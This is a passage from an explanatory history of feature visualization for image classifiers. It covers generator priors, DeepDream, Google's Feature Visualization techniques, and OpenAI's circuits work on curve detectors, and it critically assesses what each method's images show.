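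The method drew whole objects for some classes but only patches of fur or part of a bus for others. In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues took five of the classes that gave only parts and moved the photographs showing the whole object in a standard view into new classes. After the network was trained on all 1,005 classes, the method drew a complete bus with wheels and windows for the new "school bus" unit and a dog standing on its feet for the new "Irish terrier" unit.

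They also counted how often photographs in the original classes showed a standard view. Only 2 percent of the school bus photographs and 4 percent of the terrier photographs did, compared with 31 percent for table lamps and 49 percent for bramblings, both of which the method had drawn whole. The match between these percentages and the method's images wasn't perfect. Cups and joysticks had similar percentages, 18 and 19, but the method drew only the joysticks in a standard view.

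These results show that the classifier can affect the pose, but they have a weakness similar to the scrambling experiment's, because splitting the classes by pose made pose relevant to the label. The counts avoid that problem because they come from ordinary classes. However, the generator learned from the same photographs as the classifier, so the standard view of a table lamp could come from either network.

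### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tended to produce the same kind of picture from every random start. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it always produced a close-up of one plant against a green background. These pictures resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most, but lacked the variety of cardoon photographs in general. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017) replaced the search for one best code with a process that keeps moving between codes.

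Each update has three terms. For a class $c$, it is

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(y_t) - y_t\big) + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log P_c(G(y_t))}{\partial y_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

The first term is the prior. $R$ is a denoising autoencoder, which takes a code and returns a more typical one. If one number in the code is 6 and $R$ returns 5, this term pushes the number down. The second term, the condition, changes the code to raise the classifier's probability for the class. The third term adds random noise so that the process reaches a wider range of codes.

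Earlier methods fit the same formula if the search changes pixels instead of a code. With only the condition term, the search produces fooling images. Adding a prior that pulls every pixel towards zero gives the decay used by Simonyan and colleagues and by Yosinski and colleagues.

The formula also explains why earlier researchers may have had poor results when they maximized a class probability. The gradient of $P_c$ contains $P_c$ as a factor, so it is close to zero when the probability is 0.001. The gradient of $\log P_c$ doesn't have this factor.

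In the best version, the group built $R$ from networks it already had. The generator produces an image from the code, and AlexNet turns the image back into a code. With this prior, the process moved much more readily between pictures. The pictures for "volcano" showed dormant and erupting volcanoes with one or two peaks, forests or glaciers below them, and skies from midday blue to black. To display them, the researchers generated 2,000 images, discarded those with a class probability below 0.97, and picked 400 of the rest at random.

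A separate classifier from Google put 59.6 percent of such images in the intended class, compared with 76.1 percent of real photographs. Images within a class also still varied less than real photographs did.

The greater variety of images was useful for studying hidden units. Images generated for the face channel in AlexNet's fifth layer, which Yosinski and colleagues had studied with a webcam, included human faces from several angles, dogs' faces, masks, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. A single preferred input would probably have shown only one of these. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that unexpected cases like the houses could help predict where a network will fail.

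But the individual pictures became weaker evidence about the network. The process approximately samples images in proportion to $p(x)\,P_c(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the prior probability of an image. If the prior were perfect and produced only real photographs, every picture would be flawless, even for a classifier that recognized robins only by a red patch. The robins would have beaks and feet because birds with red patches have them. Only the collection as a whole could reveal the classifier's reliance on red patches, for example if red apples appeared among the robins.

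The strength of the prior, $\epsilon_1$, also affected the results. For "planetarium", the process stayed on one image when $\epsilon_1$ was zero, moved between different planetariums when it was small, and drifted through generic images when it was too large, because the prior had overridden the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues chose an $\epsilon_1$ of 0.00001, with $\epsilon_2$ at 1, because it gave the best quality and diversity. This was a sensible choice for building a good image generator, which was one of their aims alongside studying units.

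Even a learned prior didn't eliminate fooling images. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, some images scored high for a caption but were unrecognizable. Other images failed because their captions included things outside the generator's training classes, such as people and giraffes. This gap in the training classes may also help explain DGN-AM's poor faces.

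### Evolving pictures for neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists used the fc6 generator to search for the images that most strongly activate real neurons. A real neuron provides no gradient, so Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used a genetic algorithm. They showed a monkey 40 generated images for a tenth of a second each and counted how often the neuron fired. The codes for the ten images that produced the most firing went into the next generation unchanged, together with 30 new codes made by mixing and altering the old ones. The process ran for up to 250 generations and took one to three hours.

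The researchers ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Responses to the generated images rose significantly in 45 of the experiments. In 25 experiments, the strongest responses to generated and comparison images differed significantly, and in 24 of those the response to the generated images was stronger. Experiments on one neuron repeatedly produced images of a brown object topped by a pinkish region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, that neuron responded best to monkeys' faces and torsos.

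Ponce and colleagues checked the generated images in two ways. In the primary visual cortex, where neurons prefer edges at known angles, the angles in the images agreed with those measured using striped patterns (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data). In the inferior temporal cortex, neurons responded more strongly to new photographs that resembled their generated image than to those that didn't. They measured this resemblance in fc6, and for some neurons the comparison was largely between animals and objects with straight edges, so the result supports the general theme of an image more than its details.

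Unlike CaffeNet's units, these neurons are also independent of the generator, which was trained to invert CaffeNet. This removes one source of agreement between prior and target, but the generator still limits what the experiment can find.

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the procedure on artificial networks, where they could compare the results with more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the best photograph gave an activation of 40.55 and the generated image gave 72.42. A response so far outside the normal range is the warning sign that Berkes and Wiskott described. A generator prior therefore makes the images look more natural but doesn't remove the problem.

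Xiao and Kreiman also trained a generator on scenes instead of ImageNet photographs, and it worked about as well on both kinds of classifier. However, they measured only how strongly the images activated the units, and two generators could score equally well on that measure while producing quite different images.

### Two generators for the same neuron

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared the pictures produced with two generators. In each session, responses from one recording site in a monkey's visual cortex guided two searches at once, one using the fc6 generator, which they call DeePSim, and the other using BigGAN, a later generator that produces images of realistic objects.

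For one site in the inferior temporal cortex, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two images excited the site about equally. The bird's neck had a curved edge like the one in the DeePSim image, so the site probably responded to the edge. BigGAN added the grass and the rest of the bird.

Across sites, the two searches produced images that differed as a whole but shared some local features. Wang and Ponce mapped which areas in each image best predicted the responses. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites. In a network's feature space, image pairs from the same site had a similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites. The site therefore had a measurable effect on both images, but it was small compared with the other influences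 on their appearance.

BigGAN was more realistic but less flexible than DeePSim. When Wang and Ponce tried to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to draw an object whatever the target was. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream* attributes DeePSim's range partly to codes outside its training data, which can produce images that don't resemble any particular object.

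This affected the searches too. In the primary visual cortex, DeePSim raised the response in all ten sessions and BigGAN in none. In the inferior temporal cortex, DeePSim succeeded in 67 of 106 sessions and BigGAN in 65. In artificial networks, DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, including the final class outputs. Choosing the generator with the most realistic pictures would therefore have produced weaker stimuli for those units.

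Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the generators differ in design, training and the kind of code they use, and that the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Comparing two generators is still a practical way to address the objection to learned priors. Features that appear with both are more likely to reflect the neuron, although both generators were trained on ImageNet and could share some biases.

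### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, have since become another source of priors. Some of them require an input that specifies what to draw. The one that *DAM* (2024) uses to explain classifiers of three-dimensional shapes requires the label of the target class. If the target is the "car" unit, the diffusion model receives the label "car" and could draw a car without any help from the classifier.

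The method maximizes two units at once by alternating between one unit's label and gradient and the other's. The results include a car body with wings and a table with a backrest. *DAM* presents these mixtures as "side evidence" of which features represent each activation. But the diffusion model received both labels in turn, so it may have added the wings without the classifier's help. Running the same procedure without the classifier's gradient would show how much of the mixture remains.

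*DEXTER* (2025) makes the text prompt part of the search. A text encoder converts a learnable prompt into numbers, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produces an image from them. The gradient then passes from the chosen units in a classifier back through the image generator to the prompt. Because the activation influences the subject of the image, the classifier has a larger role than in a method that fixes the label. Stable Diffusion still determines most of what the prompt doesn't specify.

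Other researchers have avoided generators. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a model that predicts brain-scan responses from the activations of an ordinary vision network, and then optimizes images for the predicted responses. The stated reason is that methods based on GANs or diffusion models work with only a few kinds of network and training. Avoiding generators also prevents them from adding objects, such as a bird or a lawn, to the picture.

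## Google, 2015–2017: from DeepDream to feature visualization

A group at Google also searched for images directly, without generators, and focused on improving the search. Its first results became famous as art. Miller recounts in *DeepDream* that Alexander Mordvintsev, a Zurich engineer whose official job was to keep spam and pornography out of search results, wrote the program's first version one night in May 2015. He built on papers by an Oxford team that had reconstructed images from a network's inner layers, a description that fits Mahendran and Vedaldi's work on inversion.

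In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka presented activation maximization for classes such as "banana" in *Inceptionism* (2015), along with a new variant that starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a whole layer responds to. Two weeks later they released the code in a post called *DeepDream* (2015), the name by which the technique became known.

### Amplifying a whole layer

To make a DeepDream image, the user chooses a photograph and a layer, but no unit. The program then changes the photograph to increase

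$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2,$$

where the sum runs over the activations $a_i$ of all the units in the layer. The sensitivity of this quantity to any one activation is the activation itself. In Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the program therefore copies the layer's activations and sends them back towards the pixels as the signal. To maximize a single unit, it would send back 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others.

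Squaring the activations favours units that are already active. Suppose brightening a pixel by 1 raises a "bird" unit by 1 and lowers a "fish" unit by 1, and their current activations are 3 and 1. The pixel's gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, so a step of 0.1 times the gradient brightens it by 0.2 and changes the activations to 3.2 and 0.8. The gradient is now 2.4, and the next step gives 3.44 and 0.56. If the program maximized the plain sum instead, the two effects would cancel and the pixel would not change. Mordvintsev and his colleagues described the same feedback with clouds. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it more bird-like, and the layer responds more strongly to birds on the next pass.

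The notebook also processes the image at four sizes, which it calls octaves. It first shrinks a picture 1,024 pixels wide to about 373 pixels and takes ten steps. It then enlarges the result by a factor of 1.4 and takes ten more, repeating this until the picture is back to full size. A dog's face 100 pixels wide at the smallest size ends up about 274 pixels wide, and later steps add smaller faces inside and around it. Before each step, the notebook shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction. Mahendran and Vedaldi later borrowed this technique, called jitter.

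DeepDream's results depended on the photograph, the layer and the training data. Lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while higher ones added animals and buildings. Towers and pagodas tended to appear on horizons, and birds and insects in leaves. Evans attributes the many dogs to training on ImageNet, where a network must learn to distinguish 120 breeds. A network trained on Places, MIT's collection of scenes, produced arches and windows instead.

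DeepDream gives a rough idea of how complex a layer's features are, which is all that Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed for it as an analysis tool. It isn't a good way to study a single unit, because a dog's face that DeepDream produces in a picture of clouds could come from one channel or from a hundred acting together.

### Dumbbells with arms

The class images in the same post were more useful for checking what a network had learned. When the team generated images of dumbbells from noise, the results included muscular arms holding them. The team suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm, and that such images could help correct mistakes in training.

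The prior probably didn't supply the arms. The post describes it as a requirement that images have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. According to *Feature Visualization*, the 2015 work also included experiments with a Gaussian mixture model for class images. Nguyen and colleagues describe this in their survey as a model of patches of real photographs. Such a model could supply realistic skin colours but is very unlikely to supply a whole arm.

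The arms in the dumbbell images are fairly good evidence that something arm-like raises the dumbbell score. They don't show that the network fails to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor, or that every dumbbell in the training set had an arm attached. The post doesn't mention checking either, though one could run the network on pictures of dumbbells alone and look through the training photographs.

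### What to maximize

By 2017, Olah and Mordvintsev had turned from whole layers to individual channels. With Ludwig Schubert, they published *Feature Visualization* in the online journal Distill, with an image for every channel of GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues had introduced this 22-layer network in *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (2015).

The article treats the choice of objective as separate from the choice of prior. Writing $a_{x,y,z}$ for the activation of channel $z$ at position $(x, y)$, the main objectives are:

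| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| One unit | $a_{x,y,z}$ |
| A channel | the average of $a_{x,y,z}$ over all positions |
| A layer (DeepDream) | the sum of $a_{x,y,z}^2$ over all positions and channels |
| A direction | the average of $\sum_z v_z\,a_{x,y,z}$, with a chosen weight $v_z$ for each channel |
| A class score | $S_k$, the output for class $k$ before softmax |
| A class probability | $P_k$, the output for class $k$ after softmax |

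Most of the published images use the channel objective, although the captions call the targets neurons or units. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up by the same team, explains that these images fill with copies of a pattern because each extra copy raises the average. An image full of eyes therefore doesn't mean that a unit prefers many eyes to one.

Maximizing a single unit avoids the copies, but it doesn't show which parts of the picture matter. The follow-up addresses this by letting the image be partly transparent. At every step, the program places the image over a new random background and multiplies the objective by one minus the image's average opacity. Areas that contribute little then tend to become transparent, because making them opaque would lower the objective overall. Yosinski and colleagues had a similar aim when they erased pixels, but they assessed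 each pixel separately instead of adjusting the whole image together.

To visualize a class, the team preferred to maximize its score rather than its probability because the images looked better. Simonyan and colleagues had also preferred scores. The usual explanation is that a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. Another possibility is that softmax makes the search harder. The researchers tried an equivalent formula that is usually easier to optimize, and it didn't seem to help. This is some evidence against the second explanation, though they report it only as their experience.

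### Combinations of channels

The researchers could use the direction objective to picture several channels at once. When they added a channel that responds strongly to black and white to one that responds strongly to mosaics, the search produced a black-and-white mosaic. They also made sequences of images that move gradually from one channel's objective to another's. Because separate searches put eyes and other landmarks in different places, the researchers had the images in a sequence share some of their parameters, which kept the landmarks lined up.

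These attractive examples are weak evidence that combinations generally behave so neatly. The article states that its examples of random directions were hand-picked for interpretability. The team also admitted that they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions, or whether any directions are especially meaningful. Adding two channels shows only how those two interact, while a real photograph activates hundreds at once.

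The channel that responded to cats, foxes and cars led the researchers to question whether single neurons are the right units for understanding a network. Feature visualization can produce an image for any direction in a network's activation space, but it doesn't identify which directions are worth visualizing.

### Several pictures of one channel

A search normally produces one extreme example of what activates a channel, whereas a dataset contains many examples, including images that activate it only moderately. Nguyen and colleagues had tried to recover this variety by starting the search from different averages of photographs. *Feature Visualization* instead optimizes several images together and rewards differences between them.

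The comparison uses a Gram matrix, an idea from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. For each image, the program computes

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\; a_{x,y,j},$$

which measures how strongly channels $i$ and $j$ are active in the same places. It then adds the following term to the objective, usually with some weight:

$$C_{\mathrm{diversity}} = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_q)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_p)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_q)\|}.$$

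Here $p$ and $q$ are two of the images, and $\mathrm{vec}$ flattens a matrix into one long list of numbers. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and it equals 1 when the lists are proportional.

Suppose a layer has a channel for stripes and one for dots, each with two positions. An image with stripes on the left gives activations (2, 0) for stripes and (0, 0) for dots, so its Gram matrix has a 4 for stripes with stripes and zeros elsewhere. Moving the stripes to the right gives (0, 2) for stripes and the same matrix. The cosine between the two matrices is 1, so the term doesn't reward moving the stripes. An image with dots instead has its 4 in the entry for dots with dots. Its cosine with either striped image's matrix is 0, so the term does reward changing the pattern.

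For one channel, the ordinary search produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur. The researchers revised their guess to fur texture and checked it against photographs that activated the channel. The photographs broadly supported the new guess, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For a channel in a higher layer, the method produced images of several kinds of ball.

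The diversity term can also mislead. The researchers warn that it can add unrelated features, such as eyes. So a reader who sees eyes in some pictures but not in others can't tell from the pictures alone whether the channel responds to them. The term can also make images differ in unnatural ways. In the ball example, it didn't separate footballs cleanly from golf balls or tennis balls. Nguyen and colleagues point out that using it means choosing how different the images should be and how to measure the difference, and neither choice has an obvious answer.

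### Shifting, turning and scaling the image

An unrestricted search still filled GoogLeNet's images with the fine patterns that earlier researchers had tried to remove with blur or total variation. The Google group relied mainly on transformation robustness, which means requiring an image to keep its effect when it is slightly moved or distorted. At each step, the program:

1. adds a border of 16 pixels
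2. shifts the image by up to 16 pixels
3. enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5 percent
4. rotates it by up to 5 degrees
5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels
6. removes the border

It then computes the gradient and updates the original image. The published pictures took 2,560 such steps.

A row of pixels shows why this suppresses fine patterns. A unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has an activation of 4 for the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1, but −4 after the row shifts by one pixel. A second unit, with weights (1, 1, −1, −1), detects a broad edge. Its activation is also 4 when the edge is centred, but only falls to 2 when the edge shifts by one pixel in either direction. If the program shifts the row by −1, 0 or 1 pixels with equal probability, the activation averages −1.33 for the stripes and 2.67 for the edge, so a search over many random shifts will keep the edge and not the stripes.

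Rotation works similarly. If an image turns by 5 degrees, a point 100 pixels from the centre moves almost 9 pixels, which disrupts a fine pattern there but leaves a dog's face recognizable. As with jitter alone, the resulting image can hide a unit's dependence on exact position.

### The same objective by another route

The article's authors considered preconditioning their largest technical contribution. It grew out of Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. A smoothness prior weakens fine patterns at every step, and coarse ones need many steps to build up. Mordvintsev instead split the gradient into fine and coarse parts, scaled them to equal strength, and recombined them. This gave smooth pictures after only ten steps at each size. The notebook also maximizes activations before the ReLU, so that a channel that starts with negative values still has a gradient.

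Olah recognized this as gradient ascent in different coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to patterns that alternate at every pixel. The 2017 method represents the image in a scaled Fourier basis. It stores the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel, and scales the waves so that coarse and fine ones have equal energy in typical images.

An image with just two pixels has one coarse pattern, in which both pixels brighten together, and one fine pattern, in which one brightens and the other darkens. We can write the pixels as

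$$x_1 = 4u + v, \qquad x_2 = 4u - v,$$

where $u$ controls the coarse pattern and $v$ the fine one. Suppose the activation's sensitivities to the two pixels are 5 and −3. An ordinary step of 0.1 times the gradient changes them by 0.5 and −0.3, which is mostly the fine pattern. The sensitivity to $u$ is 4 × 5 + 4 × (−3) = 8, and the sensitivity to $v$ is 5 + 3 = 8. Changing each by 0.01 times its sensitivity adds 0.08 to both, so the pixels change by 0.4 and 0.24. Now the step is mostly coarse, and the second pixel brightens even though that alone would lower the activation. The activation still rises, by 5 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.24 = 1.28.

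A generator can also brighten a pixel when doing so lowers the activation, but it can't produce every image. The coordinates $u$ and $v$ can represent any image, since $u = (x_1 + x_2)/8$ and $v = (x_1 - x_2)/2$ exist for any two pixel values. Each image keeps the same activation, and the peaks don't move, because the sensitivities to $u$ and $v$ can both be zero only if the sensitivities to both pixels are zero.

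The same argument works for full-size images. If $x = Mz$, where $z$ holds the new coordinates and $M$ is an invertible matrix, a small step along the gradient in $z$ changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \eta\, M M^T\, \nabla f(x),$$

where $f$ is the objective and $\eta$ is the step size. The matrix $MM^T$ changes the direction of the step, but the step is zero only where the ordinary gradient is zero. A blur applied to the image is different. It acts like a penalty that grows with frequency, so it changes which images count as best.

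A different route can still lead to a different peak, as a toy problem in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* shows. The problem is to find two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that minimize $(x^2 - 1)^2$ and $(y^2 - 1)^2$. Each function has two lowest points, at 1 and −1. Starting from $x = 0.5$ and $y = -0.1$, separate searches with small steps end at $x = 1$ and $y = -1$. Suppose instead that $x = s + p$ and $y = s + q$, with a shared part $s$, and the search adjusts all three parameters. The gradient from $x$ then raises $s$ more than the gradient from $y$ lowers it. With steps of 0.1 times the gradient, this carries $y$ past zero, and both numbers end at 1. The lowest points haven't moved, but more starting positions now lead to matching answers.

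### Is it a prior after all?

The new coordinates are based partly on photographs. The researchers scaled the waves to match typical images, measured how the red, green and blue values of pixels vary together in the training set, and used these correlations to define new colour coordinates. The search then moves more easily in directions that are common in photographs. Because it stops after a limited number of steps, natural-looking colours in the result may come partly from this choice as well as from the network.

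The researchers weren't sure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving when they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was very slowly approaching a similar result. But preconditioning seemed to reduce fine patterns even without any other restriction. They also found it hard to compare versions of the search fairly, because each has its own settings.

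The abstract of *Feature Visualization* states that visualizations are often limited by optimization problems that standard techniques can solve. Style transfer gave some support for this. It had worked well almost only with VGG networks, and people had suggested that other networks discard too much information. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports good results with another network after changing only the coordinates used to optimize the image, so that network had evidently kept enough information and the earlier optimization had failed to use it.

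### From weak priors to strong ones

*Feature Visualization* arranges earlier methods by how strongly they restrict the image:

| Restriction, from weak to strong | Example |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Erhan and colleagues' search at a fixed norm |
| Penalties on fine patterns | Mahendran and Vedaldi's total variation |
| Transformation robustness | jitter in DeepDream |
| Learned priors | Nguyen and colleagues' generators |
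| Real images only | top-activating photographs |

"Feature Visualization" acknowledged that learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures but favored the middle of the range. With a learned prior, it can be unclear which parts of a picture come from the prior, and using a very strong one is much like searching the dataset.

"Feature Visualization" (2017) described optimization's main advantage as separating the causes of a response from things that only occur alongside them. But Google's 2015 dumbbell images, which included arms, show that something can cause a high activation without being part of what people mean by the class.

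### Citations, people and code

The article's references show much of what came from the universities. The article credits Erhan and colleagues with the core idea of optimizing an image and also cites Simonyan and colleagues. It cites the Wyoming group for the fooling images, the averaged starting images and both generator methods. The Gram matrices came from style transfer research by a German university group outside this line of work, and the frequency scaling came from Mordvintsev's own notebook. The new parts were the Fourier and colour coordinates, the diversity term for pictures of units, and the combination of these with several transformations in one method that worked across a whole network.

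The article's reference list omits two important papers, Zeiler and Fergus's on the deconvnet and Yosinski and colleagues' on the Deep Visualization Toolbox. The article credits the fooling-images paper with introducing blur, but Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote that paper, cite the toolbox paper for it. The deconvnet paper's omission is easier to understand, because the article divides the field into "feature visualization", which means generating examples of what part of a network responds to, and "attribution", which means finding which part of a given example caused a response. A note adds that some earlier literature had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution, as Zeiler and Fergus had in their 2013 heading.

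People also moved between the groups. Erhan's co-authors on the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues included Ian Goodfellow, then at the University of Montreal, and Rob Fergus, who was at both New York University and Facebook. Erhan and Szegedy, both at Google, then helped to design GoogLeNet. Goodfellow handled the review of *Feature Visualization*, and its authors thanked Andrea Vedaldi, of the Oxford papers, for comments. They cited Erhan's 2009 method but didn't mention him in the acknowledgements, so nothing shows that he introduced them to it in person.

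When Google announced *Feature Visualization*, it described the work as building on DeepDream and on "lots of work by others since". Mordvintsev wrote the code behind all the experiments, and the three authors turned it into a library called Lucid. Google released Lucid in March 2018 with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the pictures in a web browser. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the last change to Lucid to February 2023 and marks the project as archived.

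In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the library and a new use for the pictures. They wrote that the 2017 work had left out how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Their new tools labelled the units active on a photograph of a puppy and a kitten with the units' optimized images, and estimated how each unit affected the answer. A user could see that a floppy-ear detector was active and raised the probability of "Labrador retriever", rather than just that "neuron 538 fired a little bit". This description depends on the optimized image being an accurate label for the unit.

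## OpenAI, 2020–2021: feature visualization as evidence for circuits

In 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan had used optimized images to label the units that were active on a photograph. Olah's next team, at OpenAI, used such labels to make sense of the weights between units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks, based mainly on GoogLeNet, which they called InceptionV1:

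- Features are the basic parts of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units, though a single unit is often enough.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand in detail.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks. The team called this universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its claims about neural networks as speculative and compares them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims have held up, and the third was badly wrong.

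### A car detector and its parts

If the weight from one channel to another is 0.8, the first excites the second, but this means little until we know what both channels detect. The team used optimized images and top-activating photographs to find out.

Their car detector is channel 447 of layer 4c, or 4c:447. Three channels in the layer below contribute to it: one for windows (4b:237), one for car bodies (4b:491) and one for wheels (4b:373). Because the layer is convolutional, each of these channels has a separate weight for every position in a small grid. The weights favour windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom. With invented numbers, and only two positions, the circuit might look like this:

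| Channel in the layer below | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1 | −1 |
| Car body | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an upright car produces an activation of 2 in the window channel at the top, and 2 in each of the body and wheel channels at the bottom. The sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the car is upside down, the windows contribute −2, the body 0 and the wheels −2. ReLU turns the total of −4 into 0, so the car detector stays inactive.

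An optimized image repeats and scatters parts, so it can't easily show whether their arrangement matters. The weights show this directly, at least for this one step.

Olah and colleagues also studied a channel that detects dogs' heads from any side. They found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which run through several layers and inhibit each other before a later channel combines them. The channel's optimized image has a geometry that no real dog could have, so someone who saw only the image might guess that the channel responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. A detector for jumbled parts would have been simpler, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced the separate pathways instead. More direct connections bypass these pathways, so the network may still respond to some jumbles.

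Reading a circuit this way requires every label to be right. If 4b:373 responds to any dark disc, the arithmetic stays the same, but "wheels below windows" is the wrong description. Many of the network's layers also reduce the number of channels before applying a larger filter. The researchers simplified these layers by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. They also left many small weights unexplained.

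A claim about a circuit is easier to test than a claim about a picture, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. *Zoom In* proposes this test for the dog circuit but leaves it to a later article.

### Ten curve detectors

The team made its most thorough case with ten channels in layer 3b that respond to curves at different angles. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curve detectors because they are only a modest step beyond the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepted. A computer can also draw as many curves as an experiment needs, and the channels are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace every connection back to the image.

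The table lists the main evidence from the two articles, along with a later one on the circuit's weights.

| Evidence | Finding | Does it need optimized images? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Curves every time, even with the diversity term | Yes |
| Photographs at all levels of activation | Clear curves at the top, flawed or off-angle ones lower down | No |
| Rotated photographs | As one channel's activation falls, that of the channel for the next angle rises | No |
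| Computer-drawn curves | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average | No |
| Weights from the layer below | Simpler curve detectors excite the channel where their angle matches the curve | Partly, to label the earlier channels |
| Hand-written replacement | Responses similar to those of the original channels | No, though the images may have helped in designing it |

Most of the work with photographs concerned one channel, 3b:379, which detects curves. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so someone who looked only at those could mistake it for a clock detector. The optimized image shows a curve without a clock. The drawn curves are more direct evidence, because a plain arc on an empty background also activates the channel strongly.

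Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle and images with no curve. At high activations, nearly all the images were curves. But the channel is active in only about 11 percent of cases, and most of those activations are weak. At weak activations, Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images.

The team judged how much the weak activations matter by calculating each activation level's share of the channel's average output. For example, if nine images give an activation of 1 and a tenth gives 9, the tenth contributes half of the total. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the output of 3b:379.

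*Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. To check individual photographs, the team multiplied the activations in layer 3a by their weights to 3b:379, then optimized an image for that combination of channels. The resulting images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and the article suggests that the channel is "a superhuman curve detector" in these cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method draws what the earlier channels respond to, and the ones with large weights to a curve detector mostly respond to lines and curves. It might draw a curve even when the photograph has none. Having a second person label the same photographs would have been a better check.

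The drawn images also revealed a weakness that the optimized ones had not. Barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations. In another experiment, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. The channels responded when one of the lines matched part of their preferred curve, though less strongly than they did to curves, and the response grew as the corner became rounder.

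In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had worked out from GoogLeNet. The artificial curve detectors responded much like the real ones across a range of angles and radii, though they worked less well with colours and textures. This is probably the best evidence that the team understood the mechanism, since a badly mistaken account of the circuit would be unlikely to produce a working copy. However, the comparison used drawn curves, so the original channels may still have some other role in photographs.

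The case for curve detectors would therefore be nearly as strong without optimized images. The images were more useful for noticing new things. They show short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team called combing. Nobody had predicted this, and the researchers could only guess at the reason. Many real curves may have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel, or combing may be a side effect of how the circuit checks for contrast.

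### From curves to the rest of the network

Studying the ten channels took months, which isn't practical for a whole network, but *Curve Detectors* argues that such long study is rarely necessary. The team had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. It considers optimized images and top-activating photographs, taken together, strong evidence of what a unit does.

The first impression of the curve detectors held up, which is encouraging, but they were an easy case. The other tests take much more work in higher layers. Testing the dog's head channel with artificial images, for example, requires a three-dimensional model of a dog. Optimized images therefore matter most in the higher layers, where they are hardest to check.

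*Zoom In* argues that optimized images can still be trusted because they contain only what raised the activation, which establishes a causal link. This is roughly right, apart from side effects of the Fourier coordinates, and it is a real advantage over photographs of clocks. But a pattern that raises the activation may rarely appear in the unit's usual input, or may not be necessary to activate the unit.

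The evidence for universality was thinner, and Olah and colleagues called it "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Similar pictures from two networks don't prove the features are the same, since a detector for fur and one for dogs' bodies would often be active together. The team wanted to find the same weights between the same features in several networks, but hadn't yet done so.

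### Cats, cars and superposition

Some units don't fit any single label. Channel 4e:55, which had already appeared in *Feature Visualization*, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The team called such units polysemantic neurons.

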